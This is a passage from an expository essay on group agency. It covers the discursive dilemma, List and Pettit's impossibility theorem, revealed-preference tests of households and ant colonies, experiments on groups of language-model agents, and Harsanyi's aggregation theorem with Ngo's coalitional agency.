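|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A three-member committee that votes by majority can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even though each member is consistent. Suppose members 1 and 2 accept p, and members 1 and 3 accept q. Only member 1 accepts both, so the majority rejects "p and q". Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. It is now called the *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

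List and Pettit (2002) describe a more extreme case in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three people who own the company they work for must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable, but each doubts a different one of these conditions. A majority of two to one therefore accepts each condition, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

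The votes can also be months apart. A political party might decide by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere, and a majority may well oppose that. Any group with a long-term purpose faces this problem, because its earlier decisions bear on its later ones.

If three voters each had an even and independent chance of accepting p and of accepting q, their 64 possible combinations of views would be equally likely. Six of these, or about 9%, produce the contradiction. In very large groups the figure approaches 25%, because p and q both win majorities a quarter of the time while only about a quarter of the members accept both. Colleagues rarely hold such independent views, so real committees probably contradict themselves less often.

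### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume a group of at least two people, each of whom has a complete and consistent set of views and accepts whatever follows from them. The questions include p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". They then set three conditions for a procedure that turns the members' views into the group's:

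- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of views that such members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set of views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views that includes everything those views imply.

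The promotions committee illustrates the proof. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the committee must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q imply "both". If it accepts none, it must accept "both" to have an answer to every question, but "both" implies p, which it has rejected.

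The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. If members are added in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, the three statements still have equal support. In a group with an even number of members, "both" and "not both" can have equally many supporters, and the procedure would then have to accept or reject them together.

Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity does not help, because those rules satisfy the same three conditions. A group that wants consistent views must give up one of the conditions or leave some questions unanswered.

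### How groups restore consistency

Under *premise-based voting*, the group gives up systematicity. The committee votes only on p and q and derives the conclusion from the results. Both premises pass, so the candidate is promoted, although two of the three members would have refused her. In the worker-owned company, the same rule approves a sacrifice that nobody supports. The group's view still depends on what its members think, but polling them on the conclusion would not reveal it.

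The rule works only if members agree on which statements are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. It also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Member 2 thinks the candidate has enough experience, but can block her promotion by voting that she doesn't. The committee's recorded views would then be consistent but would differ from what most of its members believe.

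A committee can instead vote on everything, check the results and send any contradiction back to the members. It can then promote the candidate after all, decide that she lacks experience, or decide that she would work badly with her colleagues. Each of these overrules the majority on one question, so unless somebody changes their mind, the committee again adopts a view that most members reject. Revision at least lets members give up the judgment they are least sure of, but somebody has to notice the contradiction first.

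No repair is necessary if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent.

A group can also require more than a bare majority. List and Pettit report that with k questions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions. The committee has three questions, so it would need more than two-thirds, which in a group of three means everyone. Its members don't all agree on any question, so it would have no view on the candidate. List and Pettit think most groups run this way would never get anything done.

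Not everyone thinks a group should have to reason like a person. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who were among the legal scholars who first described the problem in courts, write that Pettit wants to "personify" communities by holding the group itself accountable for reasoned choice. They see the paradoxical cases as an obstacle to that ambition. List and Pettit answer that groups such as parties, churches and public bodies have to justify their decisions to members and outsiders, and cannot do so if each decision ignores the ones before it.

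### Testing a group for consistent views

The theory suggests an operational test. A tester privately asks each member sets of logically connected questions. The group then answers the same questions through its usual procedure, preferably each on a separate occasion, so that it has to take account of its earlier decisions. The private answers show where a separate majority vote on each question would produce a contradiction. If the group contradicts itself in those places and nobody notices, that is evidence against its having views of its own. If it avoids or repairs the contradictions, and then acts on the result, that is evidence in favour.

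A tester learns very little from sets of questions on which the majorities don't conflict. At the 9% rate calculated above, a tester who tries ten sets has about a 37% chance of finding no conflict, and with fifty sets the chance falls below 1%. It would be more efficient to learn the members' views first and choose questions that divide them.

A group with a dictator passes this test trivially, because one member's answers always become the group's answers and the group is exactly as consistent as that person. This procedure satisfies universal domain and systematicity and violates only anonymity. To detect it, the tester can change what each member knows, one at a time, and see whether the group's answer changes. If only one member's opinion ever makes a difference, that member is the agent and the others are assistants.

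Companies often have a milder version of this arrangement. List and Pettit mention that directors have implicit authority to stop a company from contradicting itself, though the shareholders can revolt. The tester would learn more here by watching what happens when the directors are replaced. If the new directors treat the old decisions as binding until they openly revise them, the decisions belong to the company more than to any director.

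A system can also be consistent without being an agent. A spreadsheet that counts the votes on p and q and fills in the conclusion never contradicts itself, but it has no goals. The test therefore covers both a group's beliefs and whether the group acts on them. Whether the members' preferences combine into a single utility function is a separate problem. An occasional failure doesn't disqualify a group, since people contradict themselves too.

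Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group could become an agent at all. Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could do this together unless they were already an agent. One possible reply is that the first step can be an ordinary joint action. List says that joint actions may be ingredients of group agency without being enough for it, and three people can each agree to a voting rule before the rule has produced any group view.

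### Shared intention and joint commitment

Several philosophers start from the members' attitudes to one another instead of the group's procedures. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house together when each intends that they paint it, their detailed plans are compatible, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their plans are incompatible if one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue.

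Margaret Gilbert thinks this picture leaves out what the members owe each other. In her account, they make a *joint commitment* to act as a body, and nobody can cancel it alone. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Raimo Tuomela distinguishes people who act as group members, for the group's reasons, from people who cooperate for private reasons.

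These accounts suggest looking for evidence that the consistency test doesn't measure. A tester could make one painter's half of the job harder and see whether the other helps. Following Gilbert, the tester could have a member drop out and see whether the others object to a broken commitment or merely make new arrangements. Following Tuomela, the tester could remove the private rewards and see who carries on. None of these observations would be conclusive, since a painter may help out of kindness and members may object only because they were inconvenienced.

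List and Pettit reply that acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. The rescuers on the beach share an intention in Bratman's sense but have no way of forming goals for other situations. List makes a similar point about striking workers and about villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. Requiring every member to share the intention also seems too strict, since a company can pursue a strategy while many of its employees care only about their wages.

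This reply works less well against Gilbert. People can be jointly committed to upholding a view that none of them holds personally, as premise-based voting may require. Her account and List and Pettit's could both be true of the same committee. The voting rule would explain which view the committee takes, and the joint commitment would explain why the outvoted members stand by it.

Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the issue because their test uses only behaviour. They note that much of the philosophical work requires more, for example that members form mental models of their collaborators. A behavioural test is convenient for AI agents, whose intentions are hard to verify, but it does not distinguish members who are committed to the goal from members who have merely converged on the same behaviour.

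Kirk Ludwig defends a reductive account in which there are no group minds. On his account, "We pushed the car" describes one event to which several individuals contributed. Institutions are harder to explain this way, but he does so through roles that people recognise, such as that of a spokesperson whose words count as the company's announcement. Applied to the promotions committee, this account would explain the decision entirely by three people's votes and a rule they accept.

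List agrees that the members' attitudes and the group's organisation together fix the group's attitudes, but he argues that they don't do so question by question. No rule based only on the members' views on the promotion will always give the committee's view on it. Ludwig can accept this, because his explanation can include the votes on p and q. The discursive dilemma therefore refutes the idea that a group's view is just what most members think, but not a reductive account.

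The remaining choice is largely between describing the group and describing its members, and both descriptions may predict the same decisions. The group-level description becomes more attractive when a company follows a policy it adopted twenty years ago in a vote that nobody there remembers. An explanation in terms of individuals is still possible, but it would have to trace two decades of their decisions. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) continues the dispute, contrasting List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how people come to share intentions.

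### Group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence

List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI in which the "hardware" is social instead of electronic. Group agents and electronic AI systems are both artificial systems that gather information from several sources, update their beliefs and act on their goals. He concludes that we should hold both to similar standards.

List's main concern is responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that an autonomous AI system could also cause harm for which no individual is fully responsible, even if its developers and operators had all been careful. One remedy is to hold the company or the AI system itself responsible.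 This makes sense only if it can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. Being an agent is not enough, since many animals are agents and we don't hold them responsible.

He therefore proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they are set up to meet these conditions. For autonomous AI systems, he would accept legal representatives taking on full responsibility instead. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability fill the gap only where holding the group responsible is already justified on independent grounds.

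List also notes that a company's attitudes are made up of its members' attitudes. One might therefore suspect that they are nothing more, and the impossibility results help to answer that suspicion. An AI system's designers, by contrast, only cause its attitudes. A team of AI agents resembles a company because its decisions consist of what its members decide. If the team decides by voting, the impossibility theorem applies to it just as it does to a human committee.

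### Groups of language-model agents

Recent experiments on groups of language models have measured agreement and accuracy more than consistency across connected questions. They are still relevant to the test because they indicate how such groups come to have a single view.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each agent started with one person's answer from before the discussion. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on the scoring method. About a fifth of the people never posted, whereas the agents almost always did, but even in a comparison that matched the groups for participation, the agents' rate of consensus was higher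 than the humans' by 34 percentage points with models in chat mode and 44 points in reasoning mode. Consensus among the agents did not indicate whether their answer was correct.

Agents that converge so readily will seldom face a discursive dilemma. Their answers may be perfectly consistent, but only because the agents no longer disagree in ways that would test the group.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) points to one source of the agreement. Even when agents started with different evidence and positions, discussion often moved them towards the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. The agents also lost facts during discussion. Of the cases that the model judged correctly with the full context, the group got 19.2% wrong. The shared model influences the group much as the dictator does, except that no single agent holds the power. Changing one agent's information might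 not reveal this influence, so a tester should also compare the group's answers with those of a single copy of the model, and repeat the test with a team of different models.

In some teams, one member openly has a role like the dictator's. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives (2026)* uses a "representative agent" that reads the other agents' responses and produces "a single, coherent conclusion". Because one model writes that conclusion, its coherence is weak evidence that the group is coherent. A more informative test would hold the representative fixed, vary the other agents' responses, and measure how much the conclusion changes.

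The tester could present the coding team with the same dilemma. Three agents would review a proposed cache, which the team should adopt only if it is safe (p) and saves enough time (q). The tester would tell one agent to apply lenient standards to both questions, another to be strict about speed and the third to be strict about safety, then choose a cache that meets only the lenient standards. The votes would follow the same pattern as the promotions committee's. Giving the agents different standards works better than giving them different evidence, because agents that can pool their evidence have good reason to agree. Later, the tester would ask the team whether to extend the cache to other pages, and check whether the answer fits what the team had already decided about safety and speed.

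## Could one set of preferences explain the group's choices?

A group can answer questions consistently and still act as though it wanted different things on different days. Economists check for this with *revealed preference*, which means inferring what someone prefers from what they choose. They test whether a single ranking of the options could have produced all the choices. The method doesn't require meeting minutes, interviews or access to anyone's thoughts, so in principle it can be used on colonies and AI systems as well as shoppers.

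### The generalised axiom

Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Ben, spend £5 a week on tea and coffee for their office. In the first week, tea costs £1 a packet and coffee costs £2, and they buy one packet of tea and two of coffee. In the second week, the prices swap, and they buy two packets of tea and one of coffee.

Each basket cost £5 when the office bought it, and the other would have cost £4. In the first week, the office bought the first basket when it could have had the second and £1 of something extra. In the second week it made the opposite choice, again with £1 to spare had it bought the other basket. If more is always better, the first basket must rank both above and below the second, so no single ranking can explain both choices.

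The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends this check to any number of choices. Here xₜ is the basket bought on occasion t, and pₜ·xₛ is what basket xₛ would have cost at that occasion's prices. Basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that the buyer could have afforded xₛ but chose xₜ. It is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. Whenever this holds, GARP requires that pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ, meaning that xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ when the buyer chose xₛ.

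In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys GARP if and only if some increasing, concave utility function explains them. (Concave means, roughly, that each extra packet adds less than the one before.) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson's weaker axiom of 1938 to Hal Varian's testing procedure of 1982. The function must be increasing to rule out one that values every basket equally.

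A computer can run the test by looking for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra pound, for each purchase, such that for every pair

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives N² of these inequalities in 2N unknowns for N purchases. For the office, they require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Since λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

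Yet each colleague's own choices may be consistent. Suppose Ann always spends four-fifths of her budget on coffee and Ben spends four-fifths of his on tea. If Ann shops in the first week and Ben in the second, they buy exactly these baskets. Had Ann shopped in the second week too, she would have bought half a packet of tea and four packets of coffee. That basket would have cost £8.50 at the first week's prices, so choosing it wouldn't have clashed with her earlier choice.

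Real buyers make mistakes, so economists also measure how far a set of choices is from being consistent. The usual measure, the *critical cost efficiency index*, counts a rejected basket as worse only if it cost less than some fraction of the budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The office scores 0.8, because the basket it rejected always cost four-fifths of what it spent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if two baskets cost exactly the same. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract. Here a trader could buy each basket for £4 in the week when the office doesn't want it and sell it to the office for £5 in the week when it does.

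### What passing proves

Two purchases are far too few for this test. If the office picked a point at random on each week's budget line, a contradiction would arise only when each basket was cheaper than the budget at the other week's prices. Each basket has a one-in-three chance of that, so random choices pass eight times out of nine. With ten purchases at each set of prices, they pass only about 3% of the time. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this comparison with random choosers to Gary Becker in 1962. Passing is uninformative if no contradiction was possible. For data with no contradictions, the paper also describes an index that measures the smallest change in the budgets that would have produced one.

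More data won't remove every alternative explanation. Suppose Ann and Ben have opposite tastes and no common goal. Each week they split the money evenly and buy separately. Together they buy 2.5 packets of tea and 1.25 of coffee in the first week, then 1.25 of tea and 2.5 of coffee in the second. With this fixed split, their totals exactly match those of one person who always spends half the budget on each drink, so the totals pass the test.

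A group can also pass the test by habitually spending fixed shares of its budget, a rule that a spreadsheet could follow and that never violates GARP. A group with a dictator can pass too, as can one whose members happen to have the same tastes. A pass therefore shows only that one goal could explain the choices. To find out whether one goal does explain them, a tester has to change something that would matter to Ann and Ben separately but not to a single buyer, such as who holds the money.

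### Do families spend as one person?

Economists have asked this question about families for decades. In the traditional *unitary model*, as the economist Robert Pollak describes it, a married couple maximises a family utility function within a family budget. If the model is right, the couple should pool their income, and their spending should depend on the total, not on which of them received it.

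In the late 1970s the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives, a change that no couple had chosen. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) compares family spending before and after, concentrating on clothing because it is usually clear who wears it. Spending shifted from men's clothes towards women's and children's, which a couple with one fixed utility function should not do. Comparing couples by how much the wife earns would not be a fair test, because a wife with a paid job may need different clothes and have less time to cook.

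The benefit went to every family with children, so the study had no control group. *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher, 2014) describes two later studies of the reform. Hotchkiss (2005) added childless families for comparison, and the relative change in the ratio of women's to men's clothing was no longer statistically significant. Ward-Batts (2008) looked at a wider range of goods and found that after the reform, families spent more of their income on toys, pocket money and restaurant meals and less on cigars and pipe tobacco. Couples without children showed no similar shifts. This wider evidence makes it hard to attribute the result to changing fashions in clothes.

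Fisher studied a later British reform. Until 2003, the government usually paid a tax credit for low-income working families along with the main earner's wages. In 2002 the average award was about £81 a week, and main earners in the couples receiving it earned an average of about £201 a week before tax. The reform left the total much the same but sent the part for children to whichever partner mainly looked after them. Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the reform affected less. He found no change in broad categories of spending, but within them families spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. The strongest effects were on things the whole family used, as families spent more on the home and less on holidays.

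Fisher calls the effects modest but inconsistent with pooling. Another explanation is that the new payment had "child" in its name. A couple with a single goal might treat money differently because of its label, so a cleaner experiment would change the recipient without changing the payment's name.

### Symmetry, and what bargaining allows

The unitary model also makes a prediction about prices. Let xᵢ be how much of good i the family buys, pⱼ the price of good j, and m its income. Economists define

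Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ × ∂xᵢ/∂m

The first term is the change in purchases of i when the price of j rises. The second adds back the effect of the family's lost spending power. If one utility function governs the family, Sᵢⱼ must equal Sⱼᵢ. For example, a compensated one-penny rise in the price of bread must change the family's purchases of meat by as much as a compensated one-penny rise in the price of meat changes its purchases of bread. The two are equal because both are the same second derivative of the lowest cost of reaching a given level of family utility, and the order in which we vary the prices doesn't matter.

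*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) tested this prediction on Canadian household surveys. The spending of single men and single women was consistent with symmetry, but that of couples was not. The comparison with singles is the best part of the design, because singles should also have failed the test if the method were at fault or if people in general were too erratic to have a utility function.

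Couples did satisfy the weaker conditions of the *collective model*, which Chiappori had developed. The model gives each partner a utility function and assumes only that the outcome is *Pareto-efficient*, so that neither could do better without the other doing worse. The couple then acts as if maximising

μU_A + (1 − μ)U_B

where μ is partner A's bargaining weight. The weight may depend on prices and on who receives the income. If μ never changes, the weighted sum is itself a family utility function and the unitary model returns. (Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which a group's utility must be such a sum.) When Ann and Ben split the budget evenly, μ stayed at one half. When they took turns, it jumped from 1 to 0.

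Purchase data can contradict this model too. In it, a price also affects purchases by shifting the weight μ, which adds a term aᵢbⱼ to Sᵢⱼ. Here bⱼ is how much the price of good j shifts μ, and aᵢ is how much a shift in μ changes purchases of good i. Any asymmetry in S must come from this term, and with at least five goods an observer can check whether the departures from symmetry have this form. A group with three decision-makers has two free weights and can depart from symmetry in more ways, so the method could in principle give a minimum number of bargaining parties.

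Some families don't even bargain efficiently. In Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that households farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, although moving some labour and manure to the women's plots would have produced more food overall.

Engineers have borrowed the collective model to detect coordination among machines. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022) counts a group of radars as coordinated if their joint response maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a linear program that searches for utilities under which the observed responses are Pareto-efficient, and *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the approach to drones. An observer needs to know only how the constraints on the machines changed and what each machine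 did.

When each member cares only about its own share, a group can pass such a test without coordinating. Two strangers with separate budgets, shopping at the same prices, would pass because each buys the best basket they can afford, and no other division of their combined spending could help one without hurting the other. Passing is stronger evidence of coordination when members affect one another directly, as radars do if their signals interfere, because separate selfish choices are then usually inefficient.

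### Colonies that are more consistent than their ants

Biologists can test whether an ant colony chooses consistently by changing the options in front of it. A consistent chooser that prefers A to B should not switch to B when a third option, worse than both, is added. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Many animals violate it. For example, an inferior third source of nectar can sway honeybees and hummingbirds that are choosing between two equally good ones.

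In 2009 Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested this on the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, which lives in colonies of 50 to 200. When a colony's nest is damaged, scouts inspect possible replacements, and once enough of them have gathered at one site, they carry the other ants there. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how 26 colonies chose between nest A, which was dark but had a large entrance, and nest B, which was bright but had a smaller, more defensible one. The colonies split about equally. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter. The decoys had no detectable effect on the choice between A and B, though with 26 colonies the researchers could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points.

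Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave lone ants and whole colonies the same kind of choice. Lone ants switched their preference between two nests when they had also seen an unattractive decoy, but intact colonies did not. This is better evidence about the group than the colonies' consistency alone would be, because if ants on their own are inconsistent, the colony's consistency cannot have come from a dictator or from like-minded members.

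The likely reason is that most ants in a colony visit only one nest, so they have nothing to compare it with and a decoy cannot distort their judgment. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models a related species using a rule by which each scout recruits nestmates if a site meets her own threshold and otherwise keeps searching. This rule can account for the colony's choice without any ant comparing nests. Someone who thinks a collective agent must represent and weigh its options might object that the colony does neither. On the behavioural view, the colony still has a real preference, even if a rule this simple produces it.

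Consistency is also a poor guide to whether something is one organism. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single body, but its preference between foods changes when researchers add another food. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that such reversals follow from the way many groups decide, in which members attract more members to an option. The best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options, so a group whose feedback is tuned for two may reverse its preference when it faces three. By this argument, colonies are not immune in general, and *Temnothorax* colonies have been shown to be consistent only in the situations that biologists have tried.

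A colony's preferences can also change. In an experiment reported in Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, 10 of 26 colonies at first preferred a nest with a small entrance to a darker one. After the colonies chose between nests that differed only in entrance size, 17 preferred the small entrance. An observer who combined the choices from before and after would find contradictions, but the colonies may have learned which feature was worth attending to. The same applies to any group that learns during the test.

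### Intent in a single decision

Kosoy's toy model of collective intent needs less data, just one joint decision. That decision must be strictly the best one for some belief and utility function.

When nothing outside the group affects the result, we can draw the model geometrically. In the game of heads, tails and coin flips, the outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT are the four corners of a pyramid, and every joint choice is a point that mixes them. The points furthest in any direction form a corner, an edge or a face, so only a corner can be the unique best choice. The double flip fails because it is at the centre of the pyramid. If one player calls heads and the other flips, their joint choice also fails because it is halfway along an edge.

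The result changes if someone outside the pair reacts to what they do. Suppose a third player wins by guessing the outcome, and the pair believes she will anticipate any definite choice. Flipping two coins is then strictly their best option, since she can guess right only a quarter of the time. The pair now has collective intent. In Kosoy's model, a tester can apply the definition to any subset of a group and treat everyone else as part of the world. A team of four has 15 such subsets, and several may pass at once.

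### Language models and their teams

Researchers have mostly applied revealed preference tests to language models one at a time. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used GARP on a single GPT model. *Revealed Rationality* suggests giving a model a role, prices and an income, and asking it to divide the income between goods. Even *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024), which studies agents that learn from one another, applies its version of the test to a single agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and do not establish that a model has a stable utility function.

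Recent results suggest that many language models don't have a single consistent set of preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £10 for one item and £7 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus £3. The models' answers departed too far from this rule for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully.

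Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found something close to Ann and Ben taking turns. They had seven models choose between pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four tasks, on city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice. A single ranking with independent random noise allows only limited inconsistency. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this limit by more than chance would explain. One model chose to sacrifice an athlete over an executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

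Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that first draws one of several consistent rankings and then chooses according to it. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents. The highest figure is the least certain, because the method was reliable on simulated data with up to four rankings but less so with five. Other mechanisms, such as comparing items on several features at once, can also produce cycles, and the researchers claim only that models behave *as if* they contained several rankings.

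For a team of such models, failing GARP would be weak evidence of disagreement between members, since each member may fail alone. A tester would need to make Browning and Chiappori's comparison with singles by giving one copy of the model the same choices. A team clearly more consistent than the single copy would resemble the ant colonies, and a less consistent team would resemble the couples.

The pooling test may be easier to run on the coding team than GARP. Suppose one agent's instructions favour speed and another's favour accessibility for disabled customers, and the team has a fixed budget of computing time that its members can freely pass to one another. The tester would give most of the budget to the first agent in half the runs and to the second in the rest. A team with one goal should divide the work the same way in both cases. If the page gets faster when the speed agent holds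 the budget and more accessible when the accessibility agent holds it, the two agents are pursuing their own instructions, even if they negotiate. The agents need different instructions for this test to work, because copies with the same instructions would probably use the budget the same way anyway.

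## Must a group with one goal have a single utility function?

Economists who test a group for consistent choice look for a single utility function that explains its behaviour. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if a group has such a function and respects its members' unanimous wishes, the function must be a weighted sum of the members' own utilities. An observer can therefore check for a weighted sum. But several kinds of group that seem stable don't fit the formula, and researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the groups or in the formula.

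### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. An agent maximises expected utility if it ranks lotteries by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit this description if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
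- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when both lotteries otherwise give C.

Now suppose that the members and the group all satisfy these axioms. Harsanyi's original further condition, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes, concerned indifference: whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is

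U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights and c is a constant.

For example, suppose the coding team's speed agent values a fast page at 1 and an accessible page at 0, while its accessibility agent values them at 0 and 1. The team values the fast page at 2 and the accessible page at 1. Each agent values a compromise design at 0.5. Both agents are then indifferent between the compromise and a coin flip between the fast page and the accessible page, so the team must be indifferent too. The coin flip is worth (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 to the team, so the compromise must also be worth 1.5, which is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5.

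The general argument works the same way. Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its valuation of a lottery can depend only on their expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and it must average the group's in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property. The indifference condition alone allows zero or negative weights, but the weights are all positive if the group also prefers any option that some members prefer and none opposes.

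Harsanyi wanted to use the result to argue for utilitarianism, and Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports that Amartya Sen and others objected. Their dispute is about ethics and doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict a group. The weights can't be read as shares of power, because multiplying all of one member's utilities by ten makes that member's weight ten times smaller without changing any of the member's choices. But an observer who knows the members' utilities can estimate the weights from a few of the group's choices and then use the theorem to predict the rest.

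### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a weighted sum is a poor basis for a coalition. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get, and they want to merge into a single agent that maximises expected utility. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets a of them, the merged agent's utility is

w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a)

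where w is Alice's weight. If w is more than a half, every extra cake for Alice raises the total, so she gets all ten. If it is less than a half, Bob gets all ten. At exactly a half, every division is worth 5, and the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes. It would give Alice all of them if doing so saved a crumb.

The merged agent also cannot strictly prefer to toss a fair coin for the cakes, since the toss is worth only the average of its two outcomes, as in Kosoy's toy model. Alice and Bob could toss a coin beforehand to decide whose utility the merged agent will serve, but the loser would then have good reason to back out.

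Critics point out that the example depends on utility being proportional to the number of cakes. If each extra cake matters less than the one before, a weighted sum can favour sharing. For example, if a person values *a* cakes at √*a* and the weights are equal, giving two people five cakes each produces a total of about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person produces about 3.2.

If Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to how much they get, they have no reason to dislike an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose their ingredients will make 12 cakes for whichever of them is easier to bake for, but only 10 for the other. Before they know who that is, each expects 5.5 cakes from dividing the ingredients equally and 6 from giving them all to that person. Both prefer the second arrangement, which is what a merged agent with equal weights would choose.

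Ngo accepts these points but thinks such a deal would fail under less ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would both have reason to misreport how hard it is to bake for them. Whoever learned they would get no cake would want to leave. A friend of Alice's could divert Bob's share by selling the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them.

### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo's alternative, *coalitional agency*, is for the members to agree on a decision procedure instead of a combined utility function. The procedure should be *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, if Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece, she does best to cut two pieces that she values equally if she doesn't know which one he will want. If an agent instead adds up reported utilities, members can gain by exaggerating. With equal weights, Bob could get all ten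 cakes by claiming that each is worth three times its real value to him.

Other groups might put each member in charge of one type of decision, pick a member at random to make each decision, or vote. Ngo expects the members to bargain over which procedure to use, because they can't foresee every decision they will face.

Ngo also admits that it is unclear what makes the coalition an agent, because a procedure turns the members' contributions into a decision but has no beliefs or goals of its own. His tentative answer is a more elaborate coalition, in which members trade predictions on a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. The market prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals. Its members could be coalitions of the same kind, which would fit Kulveit's requirement that groups and members be the same type of object. Ngo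 conjectures, but has not proved, that rational agents bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this.

### Giving up the independence axiom

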